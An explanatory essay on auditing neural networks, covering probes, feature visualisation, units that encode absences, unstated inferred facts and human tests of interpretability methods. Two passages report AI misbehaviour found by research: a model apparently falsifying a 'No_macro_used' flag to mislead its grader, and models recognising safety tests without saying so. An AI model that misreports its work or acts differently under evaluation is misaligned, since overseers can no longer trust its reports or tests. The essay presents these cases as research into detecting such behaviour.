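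### Concepts the probe dataset leaves out

Suppose a unit in a skin-cancer network responds to band-aids, but the auditor's photographs come from a clinic that removes band-aids before taking pictures. If she ranks the photographs by the unit's activation, the top twenty may all show pale patches of skin with sharp edges, and she may reasonably label the unit "pale patches". Their activations may reach 3, which looks high if she doesn't know that a band-aid would give 12.

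If a dataset has no pictures of band-aids, a researcher who thinks of them can photograph some in an afternoon. This is the clearest advantage of concept tests. However, a probe might separate the new photographs from the old ones just because band-aids are beige and rectangular, even in a network that never encountered one in training. As a control, the researcher should also photograph beige rectangles that aren't band-aids.

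A computer can also synthesise an image that activates the unit, even if the dataset has no photographs of band-aids and nobody has thought to look for them. Learned dictionaries help less because they also depend on a dataset. If a concept rarely occurs in the text used to train a sparse autoencoder, giving it a dictionary entry does little to reduce the training loss. Anthropic's researchers found that dictionaries trained on generic text missed a concept planted in a model.

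### Facts that no document states

A language model can learn a fact that none of its training documents contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 on statements that each gave the distance or compass direction between a real city and a place with a name like "City 50337". For example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney.

That distance puts City 50337 somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows it down to two points, and a third picks one of them. City 50337 was Paris, but no single statement was enough to identify it. The researchers gave distances only to real cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour, and added noise so that the distances wouldn't match memorised figures. They hid five cities in all (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos),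 with about 5,000 statements for each.

They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the statements. Across ten fine-tuned models and the five cities, it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a common food in the hidden city, giving the correct food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Because a model might say "Paris" whatever the question, the researchers also checked how often it gave the same answer when asked about a different hidden city. It did clearly better than this baseline.

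They tried four other tasks, with mixed results:

| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities it gave separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6 | The rule (divide by 3 and round down) | Stated most simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
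| Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value |

The coin task illustrates how scattered the evidence can be. The researchers calculated that distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, but each training example showed very few.

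Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model could be recalling the statements and working out the answer only when asked. They put up to 200 of the relevant examples into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. It essentially failed to identify cities, coins or hidden values, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training. If so, the weights connect City 50337 with Paris before the model is asked about it.

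The inferences were unreliable and varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. On a test of combining two learned rules, the models beat the baseline by only 6%. The researchers thought in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take much more complex inferences. That reassurance is dated, since GPT-4 already beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, and both models are now old. In later work by Betley and colleagues, summarised in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure" without being trained to describe its code.

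A search of the fine-tuning data for "Paris" would find nothing that identifies City 50337, and exact-match tracing would fail for the same reason. Influence functions might point to the distance statements, but each of the 5,000 statements would presumably get a tiny share of the credit. The auditor would still have to combine the distances to locate the city, which she could do if she suspected that the statements concealed one.

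In this experiment, the best way to find the fact was to ask the model. If a model refuses to answer or lies, a concept test could help. The auditor could train a probe to recognise Paris from ordinary sentences about it, then apply the probe to the activation for "City 50337". She would need to have Paris on her list of concepts to test, which is easy enough for famous cities but much harder for an unexpected fact about the model itself. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models often store an inferred fact by adding roughly the same direction to their activations in every context, much as steering would. An auditor with copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning could look for that direction, and may not need a list to do so. Hadley and Gultepe found such a direction in only some of their own models,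 so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred a fact.

### Patterns that people can't read

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait and researchers have filtered out every visible reference to it. Hadley and Gultepe describe the responsible patterns as invisible to human inspection.

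This is a harder problem for dataset inspection than City 50337, because reading more of the data or reading it more cleverly doesn't help. Even if an auditor traced the trait to the right documents, she wouldn't see how they were connected to it. She has to examine the trained model. If she can name the trait, she can test for it in the model's answers or activations. Otherwise, she can compare the model's activations before and after training. Hadley and Gultepe report that other researchers have found such traits this way. Both methods require access to the model, and the comparison also requires the earlier version.

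### What the model leaves unsaid

A suspicion may affect a language model's behavior without being mentioned in its outputs. If a model behaves well in a safety test because it believes it is being tested, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Developers usually detect this belief by reading what the model writes, so they miss it when the model doesn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description for references to a test, and one positive description was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed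 with the language model on 97% of them.

They applied this to 16 evaluations, some of safety and some of ability. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on ten of them, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned being tested. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This 4% baseline is rough because it comes from only 50 sessions, so a rate barely above 5% on an evaluation would be weak evidence of awareness.

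Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers tested whether the measurement changed in the expected direction. They made a steering direction by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness did not rise on any of them, although several of the decreases were small enough to be due to chance.

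These checks support comparisons between evaluations, or between two versions of the same evaluation, but they don't turn the measurement into a degree of belief. If 20% of transcripts count as aware, that doesn't mean that Opus thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it believes it is being tested one time in five. The percentage also depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 10% of transcripts would count as aware with 10 tokens per transcript, and 39% would with 50.

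What counts as awareness is also debatable. One description that counted was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions). But a student who recognises an old exam question doesn't necessarily think an examiner is watching. The overall figures combine recognising a benchmark with suspecting that a story about misconduct is a trap, though the first might change a model's behaviour less than the second.

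The method did worst on a blackmail test, in which the model reads that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will threaten to expose him. Opus stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the descriptions revealed it. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and could easily miss the sentence that stated the suspicion. But descriptions of the tokens right next to that sentence didn't mention a test either, so sampling more tokens might not have been enough. This was also the only evaluation on which Opus stated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the best chance to check the descriptions against Opus's own words. The failure suggests that if the descriptions rarely reveal suspicion on the other evaluations, that is not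 good evidence that Opus was unaware of being tested.

The researchers acknowledge that linear probes may do this job as well or better. "The model thinks it is being tested" is an easy concept to name, and a probe wouldn't have to sample 50 tokens. Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test, but it might work this out only when asked, or answer dishonestly.

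The descriptions have a stronger advantage when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in its code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone reading the code could see that this was untrue, but not why the variable was there. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade its work and meant to mislead them. That is a useful lead, but claims about a model's motives are among the hardest for researchers to verify.

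### Units that respond to an absence

A person can recognise an Irish setter partly by noticing that it doesn't have a spaniel's snout. Units in image networks can also encode the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as doing this if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

A unit needs only two things for this, a negative weight on the concept and some other source of activation. Suppose it computes 2a − 3b, where a is 1 if the image contains a setter's red coat and b is 1 if it contains a spaniel's snout:

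| Image | a | b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red coat with a spaniel's snout | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel without a red coat | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The top-activating images will all be setters, so the auditor will label the unit "red coat". That label leaves out half of what the unit computes. She can't find the other half by looking at more of the top images, because the snout keeps an image out of that set. Many networks also replace negative activations with zero before passing them on, so the unit's output is the same for the spaniel and the car.

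The auditor can instead rank images by the activation before this replacement and also look at the bottom of the list, where they would find spaniels. Hesse and colleagues do this with small patches of images and call it feature visualisation through minimisation. It adds little work to dataset inspection and fits well with Cammarata's practice of labelling a unit's positive and negative "poles" separately.

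Heatmaps need a similar change. A heatmap for a photograph of a setter can't highlight a spaniel's snout, because the photograph doesn't show one. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the heatmap for "setter" on photographs of other breeds, where the snout can appear as evidence against "setter".

To find out whether absences matter in real networks, they tested three standard ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. These were the average activations:

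| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced the average activation by 68%, while random patches reduced it by 10%. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 83% and 11%. So covering a corner of the photograph explains only part of the effect. The effect is much weaker in ViT-B/16, the only one of the three networks that uses the transformer design found in language models.

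Patches chosen for their low activation can be expected to lower it further, and the definition doesn't require them to have anything in common that a person could recognise. Nearly any unit with negative weights will encode the absence of some pattern. The interesting cases are those where a person can make sense of the pattern. Hesse and colleagues found several in ResNet-50, such as a unit that responds to border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. They say units important for one class often encode the absence of closely related classes, but they base this on looking at examples, and nobody has counted how often it happens.

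Earlier researchers had extended network dissection to give units labels with the word "not". Hesse and colleagues tested these labels by pasting the concepts that followed the "not" into images, and found that they lowered activation no more than random patches did. In VGG19 the averages were 2.51 for the concepts and 2.53 for the random patches. A "not" label means only that the unit's active region doesn't overlap with the concept, which is also true of many concepts the unit ignores.

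Absences also matter for the auditor's skin-cancer network. Some harmless moles in a widely used collection of skin photographs appear beside colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every harmless mole in the training data and to none of the cancers. They then compared ordinary training with two methods that discourage the network from using the patch. One penalises the network only for using the patch as evidence that a mole is harmless, while the other also penalises it for using the patch as evidence against cancer.

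| Training | Accuracy with no patches (%) | Accuracy on cancers with patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51 | 0 |
| Penalty for "patch means harmless" | 77 | 17 |
| Both penalties | 81 | 43 |

With only the first penalty, the network appears nearly fixed when tested on images where no cancer has a patch next to it. When a patch is added next to each cancer, the network misses 83% of the cancers, because it had learned that cancers come without patches. An auditor who examined only what the network finds in harmless moles would not have found this problem.

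The second penalty does not fully remove the bias. Hesse and colleagues say that it does, since the network's accuracy without patches matches that of a network trained on unbiased data. But the network with both penalties identifies 88% of cancers without patches and only 43% of cancers with them, so a patch still makes it miss about half of the cancers it would otherwise find.

Concept tests need little change to detect an encoded absence. If moving towards "Leonberger snout" lowered the class score for almost every photograph of a border collie, the TCAV score would be close to 0, which is as informative as a score close to 1. Few people would think to test a Leonberger concept on pictures of collies, but looking at the least activating patches would give them the idea.

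All of these experiments examined single units in image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues suggest that some concepts may similarly suppress certain next words in language models, but leave this for others to study.

### Can a network represent what its training data lacks?

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write that a model "likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data". If this were true, an auditor who read all of the training data would at least know the outer limit of what they might find in the network. Whether it is true depends on what "absent" means.

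The claim is false if a concept counts as absent whenever no document states it. No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and the model learned it anyway. A defender of the claim could reply that GPT-3.5 already had the concept of Paris from its original training and learned only a new name for it. This is fair for cities but less convincing for the experiments with functions. Treutlein and colleagues also tried rules such as "add 883", which must be much rarer in ordinary text than "add 14", and the models still did well. However, the models had learned addition beforehand, so they were combining parts they already had.

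AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, offers a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games or commentary in its training data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from the trained network. Many of these concepts became recoverable around the time the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

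Probes can succeed for the wrong reasons, as the researchers discuss. They also used a method that finds patterns in the activations without labels, and several of the patterns made sense to people. Together, these results make it fairly likely that AlphaZero learned some of the concepts human players use, but they don't show that it used those concepts to choose its moves.

The concepts were missing from AlphaZero's data only in the sense that nobody had named them. Its games must have contained many positions with, say, a badly protected king, and noticing this helps a player win. A weaker version of Feldhus and Kopf's claim is still probably true, namely that a network is unlikely to learn a concept if nothing in its training data or rewards bears on it. But this is of little use to an auditor, because she can't search documents for everything they jointly imply the way she can search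 them for a word.

Their more useful point is that written descriptions of a network's parts can't go beyond the concepts in the underlying dataset. For descriptions based on top-activating examples, the relevant dataset is the probe dataset. A language model that writes a label from twenty passages can use only those passages, however much the network under study has learned.

### Concepts that nobody has named

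Concept tests have a similar weakness, because they can find only what someone thought to test for. Feldhus and Kopf object that methods relying on a fixed set of concepts may miss anything new in the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must therefore also start from the network itself, taking it apart and finding out what each part does.

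Networks can rely on concepts that a person would not guess. One image network identified fish partly by fingers, because fishermen hold up their catch for the camera. Hardly anyone would have listed fingers as a concept for recognising fish, although looking at the training photographs might have suggested it. Another small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. A person might add 8 and 7, then subtract 12. The network used a Fourier transform, which breaks patterns down into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Looking at the training data would not have revealed it, because the data consisted of ordinary sums.

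The best reply to the objection also comes from research on AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find a chess concept that people didn't already have, "without a priori knowing what it is or where to start".

In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of concepts. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and rates some above others. The researchers compared its activations along a good continuation with those along a worse one and searched for a direction along which the good one scored higher. This direction is a concept vector, although nobody has collected examples of the concept or named it.

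This produces many directions, most of which could be useless to a person, so the researchers applied two filters. They checked that a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and testing whether this student then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They checked that it was novel by testing whether it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

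Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, saw the moves and continuations that AlphaZero preferred, and solved new positions. All four did better on the new positions than they had at first. Four people are too few to show how often such teaching would work, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. But concepts that were only noise would be unlikely to help a grandmaster, and the student networks provide separate evidence that something useful could be learned from the positions.

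The AlphaZero study shows that researchers can sometimes test for a concept without naming it first. They still need a contrast, in this case between better and worse continuations, and they assume that each concept corresponds to a linear direction in the network's activations. The contrast is easy to find in chess because AlphaZero ranks the moves itself. An auditor looking for deception would need pairs of honest and deceptive answers, and she could only collect them with deception already in mind.

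The grandmasters learned each concept by studying positions that illustrated it, without being given a definition. An auditor learns what a unit does in a similar way, by reading its top-activating examples.

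## Examples that fit more than one explanation

Even when a dataset contains photographs that would settle what a unit detects, the auditor may not see them among the top examples. Suppose she has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show dogs on grass, 5 show dogs without grass, 5 show grass without dogs, and 890 show neither. One unit detects dogs and another detects grass, and each responds equally to all 105 photographs that contain what it detects.

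The 105 dogs tie for first place on the dog unit, so the ten she sees are a random draw from them. Only the 5 dogs without grass could show her that the unit doesn't detect grass. The first of these has 95 chances in 105 of staying out of the top ten, the next then has 94 in 104, and so on. The chance that she sees none of them is

(95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) / (105 × 104 × 103 × 102 × 101) ≈ 0.60

With twenty examples the chance is still about 34%, and she would have to look at 47 to bring it below 5%. The same figures apply to the grass unit, so two units that detect quite different things can easily give her the same page of dogs on lawns. (A different collection of photographs might separate them, or suggest a third reading.)

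Assuming equal responses makes exceptions easier to find. If the dog unit responded even slightly more to a dog on grass than to a dog elsewhere, the dogs on grass would fill the first 100 places, and the top twenty would include no exceptions. Scoring a written description wouldn't help much either, because a language model given the description "grass" could correctly predict whether the dog unit was active for 990 of the 1,000 photographs.

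### Fur, foxes and cars

The InceptionV1 unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads but responds mostly to fur is a real example. Photographs of dogs' heads nearly always show fur too, so more of them wouldn't have helped distinguish the two explanations. As evidence against a head, *Feature Visualization* reports that some of the more varied synthetic images had no eyes and one included edges that curved upwards. The photograph of the spoon was the most useful because it had the texture without the head.

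The other unit is 4e:55, the polysemantic unit known for cats and cars. A varied set of synthetic images for it showed cats, foxes and cars, and the article took it to represent a strange mixture of ideas. Cammarata later read the unit as responding to a V-shaped outline, which fits the same images. More pictures of cats and cars wouldn't help decide between the two readings, since he thinks cats and cars both contain the outline. He also reports that the unit responds to the corners of pool tables, which is better evidence for the same reason as the spoon. This counts against the "cats and cars" reading, but it doesn't show whether a V on its own would activate the unit as strongly as a cat does.

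### Drawing an image from noise

The synthetic images in these cases come from optimisation, which *Feature Visualization* recommends for separating the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely occur alongside them. A computer starts with random noise and calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process many times. If x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size, each step replaces x with

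x + η∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) is the gradient, with one number for each pixel value.

Dogs and grass illustrate why this might work. Grass appears next to dogs in photographs because people take dogs to parks. In an image that starts as noise, grass should appear only if it raises the unit's activation, and it doesn't for the dog unit. The result should be a dog with no particular background.

In practice, this simple version fails because the image fills up with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add regularisation, any constraint that makes the image more natural. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this also suppresses genuine edges. They may also shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate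 the unit after these changes can grow. Another option is to use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic.

Regularisation can bring the correlates back. If the regulariser is a model trained on real photographs, it has learned that dogs tend to stand on grass and may add grass to the image. A viewer can't tell whether the grass came from that model or from the network being explained. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to searching through real photographs. Methods nearer the unconstrained end carry less risk of misleading correlations, but their images are less related to the inputs the network receives in use.

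Optimisation also tends to produce just one extreme image. To get a varied set, researchers optimise several images together and add a diversity term. For each image, they compute a table G with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. The entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations, added up over all positions in the image, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is

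−Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

summed over all pairs of different images a and b. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two tables and is close to 1 when the images combine the same patterns, so maximising the term pushes the images apart.

The diversity term exposed the fur, but it can also mislead. The article warns that pushing the images to differ can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in them. If two of four images have eyes, the unit may respond to eyes, or eyes may just have been an easy way to make the images differ.

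The researchers checked their reading of the fur unit against real photographs. A critic of this research asked in an online forum why they shouldn't just use the photographs. Another participant pointed to cases in the article where units have similar top photographs, but the synthetic images seem to show which aspect of the photographs each unit responds to. The critic accepted that synthetic images could usefully supplement real ones, but still thought the researchers should have relied less on intuition and more on testing whether the images help people do a task.

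### Tests with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind on InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is an image network that applies the same weights at every position. They describe it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it very little. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly.

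The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger (72% against 91%). Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that earlier researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

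One objection is that real photographs had an advantage because the two test images were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to real inputs. A bigger problem for the claim about causes is that someone who knows only a correlate can do almost as well on the test as someone who knows the cause. Suppose an auditor wrongly believes that the dog unit detects grass. She has to choose between a random photograph with a dog and a random photograph without one, and she guesses when both or neither contain grass. She would still be right about 97% of the time. So the 92% result shows that real photographs help people predict how a unit will respond to similar photographs, but not that people had found the cause.

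In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. The dog unit's activation falls when the square covers the dog but not when it covers the lawn, so someone who thought the unit responded to grass would tend to choose the wrong copy.

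Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images. They did equally well with real photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, and always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would have given 63%. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

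On this evidence, synthetic images don't reveal causes any better than real photographs. But the photographs also lost their large lead from the earlier test, and neither kind of image helped much. The study is limited because a square of fixed size may cover the dog's head along with some of the lawn, and because people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. Only 50 online participants saw each type of reference image, so the study could have missed an advantage of a few points.

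These results came from a single network built in 2014. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). The largest network had about 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, and two of the nine had trained on 400 million images. People were right about 80% of the time with real photographs, and neither larger networks nor more training data made much difference. They did worse with synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared the two. Training a network to resist images designed to fool it (adversarial images) made its synthetic images more helpful, but photographs were still far better.

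The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by using test images with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, instead of the photographs with the highest and lowest activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. This suggests that people had learned what a unit's most extreme photographs look like without learning what the unit computes, as one would expect if rival explanations mostly make the same predictions for those photographs. Nearly all the top photographs show both dogs and grass, and photographs that show only one of them may rank lower.

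The researchers defend the harder task as fair because the distribution of each unit's activations has a single smooth peak, with no separate group of extreme images. This defence is only partial, because a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that the same thing drives the unit at every activation level. A unit's responses to dogs on lawns, dogs on carpets and wolves could also form a single peak.

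### More realistic synthetic images

Synthetic images have become easier to recognise since these tests. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, rather than making the activation as high as possible, as earlier methods did. For each channel, it sorts the activations at different positions from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference images, and reduces the squared differences between the two lists. If the reference list is 0, 1, 5 and the synthetic image gives 0, 5, 5, the extra 5 counts as an error. This discourages the repeated eyes and patches of texture that fill many older synthetic images.

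An image generated to match the statistics of real photographs would also copy their backgrounds. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects part of an animal's face, but whose reference images mostly show animals outdoors, on grass. They weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, which they get by tracing the unit's activation backwards through the network. Channels that respond to grass may be very active, but if they contribute nothing to the face unit, their weight is near zero and the method doesn't push the image to include grass. The image can't be more reliable than the relevance estimate, because the method depends on that estimate to separate what activates the unit from what merely appears alongside it.

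Görgün and colleagues tested their images on 58 people, who rated them more highly than older synthetic images and described them more accurately. These results reveal little about what causes a unit to activate. For units inside the network, participants rated how well a synthetic image matched the real patches that most activate the unit. The method is designed to produce images with features like those of the same patches, so it should score well on this test. An image of a dog on grass would also match patches of dogs on grass better than an image of a dog alone, even if the unit ignored the grass. The main comparisons were with other synthetic images, so they don't show whether the new ones would work better than a page of photographs.

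The supplement to *VITAL* reports that people had low confidence in the images for units in the middle layers. It also reports that, across 90 units in ResNet-50, images from the older methods activated the units less, on average, than the 50 best real photographs did, even though those methods are designed to maximize activation. *VITAL*'s images activated the units slightly more than the photographs did.

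### Concept vectors that mean more than their names

An auditor who starts from a concept can choose her examples, but those examples can still fit several explanations. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, a probe that detected only grass would predict dogs with 99% accuracy.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with pictures of simple coloured shapes, so that they knew what each class depended on. They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle". In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the two vectors had no positive association. In the second, the only red shapes were triangles, and the association was small. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and the two vectors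 were almost as similar as separately trained vectors for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled.

Even slight entanglement can greatly change a TCAV score, because the score depends only on whether the dot product of the gradient g and the concept vector v is positive, not on its size. Suppose a layer has two units, one for triangles and one for red, and the class "striped triangle" depends on the first but not the second. The gradient g is then (1, 0) for every picture. A pure vector for red, v = (0, 1), gives g·v = 0. A slightly tilted one, v = (0.28, 0.96), gives g·v = 0.28 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, even though red has no effect on the class.

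Something like this seems to have happened in the second network. The label "striped triangle" depended only on stripes and triangles, yet "red" also got a high TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using red. They are right that the network can't have required red, but every red shape in this dataset is a triangle. Red is therefore excellent evidence of a triangle, and the network could sensibly have learned to give it some weight. We can't tell from the score whether it did. A striped red square, which never occurs in the dataset, would be a better test.

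Their vectors also picked up other meanings. The vector for red pointed partly away from blue and green, so it also meant "not blue" and "not green". When the stripes were on the left in every example, the vector came to mean "stripes on the left". An auditor who collected the examples without noticing where the stripes were would still label the vector "stripes".

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) investigated how much probes rely on correlates in ordinary photographs. It covered 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, with each probe trained on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. The layer studied has far more units than there were training photographs for each probe, and every probe classified all its training photographs correctly. Because many directions fit the examples perfectly, the resulting vector depends partly on the training procedure, and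 different procedures did produce noticeably different vectors.

They then trained probes on photographs that did not contain the object. For "horse", they trained a normal probe and ran it on photographs without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other photographs without horses, and tested it on photographs of real horses. Across all 148 objects, the second kind of probe averaged 74% accuracy and the normal kind 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second kind kept about three quarters of the normal probes' advantage over guessing. The average cosine between the two probes' vectors for the same object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together.

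This is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found its concept, but weaker evidence about how much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from the background. The second probe was trained on photographs selected using the first, so the two were almost guaranteed to be somewhat similar. The mistakes for "horse" could also include cows, and a probe that responds to four legs and a brown coat is much closer to the intended concept than one that responds to a field. But other checks suggest that the background matters. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues synthesised images to match their vectors, they saw roads with the cars, water with the boats, and grass or hay with the horses. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

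Researchers who find directions without labels have to inspect each one to learn what it means, but those who start with a named concept already have a label, so they rarely check whether it fits the direction.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried several ways to get better vectors. One was to train the probe to match the object's outline as well as its presence, which made the probe for "car" respond more to shiny metal and less to roads. Another was to subtract from the normal vector the part that lies along the vector obtained from the mistakes, using the same formula that removes a concept from an activation. After this, the synthetic image for "car" showed much less road and vegetation. The subtraction could also remove a real feature of the object, such as the legs that horses share with cows. It may be simpler to put the mistakes back into the training set, labelled as photographs without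 the object, and retrain the probe.

### Matched pairs, edited inputs and near misses

The best way to choose between explanations is to find inputs on which they disagree. For the unit with a page of dogs on lawns, the auditor can list some possible explanations and work out what each predicts:

| Photograph | Detects dogs | Detects grass | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a lawn | active | active | active | active |
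| The same dog on a carpet | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| The same lawn without the dog | inactive | active | inactive | active |

The top-activating examples will mostly be like the first row, where all four explanations agree. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of responses to the other two photographs, so in this idealised case she learns more from them than from another hundred photographs of dogs on lawns. Real units respond by degrees, and two photographs of the same dog may differ in lighting or pose, so she should use several matched pairs and average the differences.

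If the dataset has labels for dogs and grass, she can look at the ten photographs that show one without the other. Otherwise, she has to find or take such photographs, or edit the ones she has. Editing keeps everything else in the photograph the same, which is why Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used two copies of a single image. She can cover the dog to see whether the activation falls, or paste the dog onto a carpet to see whether the activation rises. Researchers did a test of this kind when they pasted a baseball onto a grey whale.

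Editing an image can itself affect the network, as the random patches did in VGG19. If the auditor covers the dog in a photograph with a square, she should therefore compare the result with a copy that has a square of the same size elsewhere, not with the untouched original. She should also be careful with very unnatural images, because a unit's response to a dog floating in grey space may reveal little about its response to dogs in ordinary photographs.

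A near miss is an input that has most of what the examples share but lacks the property in the label, or the reverse. The furry spoon is one, and so is an empty paddock for a probe meant to detect horses. Near misses are particularly useful for text, where changing a word or two is easy. For example, the sparse autoencoder entry that is active on "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat" might respond to units of measurement, to weights, or to quantities of goods. "10 metres of rope" has a unit of measurement that isn't a weight, "10 sacks of wheat" is a quantity of goods without a standard unit, and "She weighs 60 kg" has a weight but no goods. An entry for units of measurement should be active on the first and third of these, an entry for weights only on the third, and an entry for quantities of goods on the first two.

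The same approach could test the two readings of unit 4e:55. If the unit responds to the V-shaped outline, a plain drawing of a V should activate it fairly strongly, and rounding off the outline of a cat's face should lower the activation a lot. If it responds to cats and cars as such, the drawing should activate it only weakly, and the rounded cat's face should still activate it. An intermediate result is quite possible, in which the unit responds most to a V surrounded by fur or headlights.

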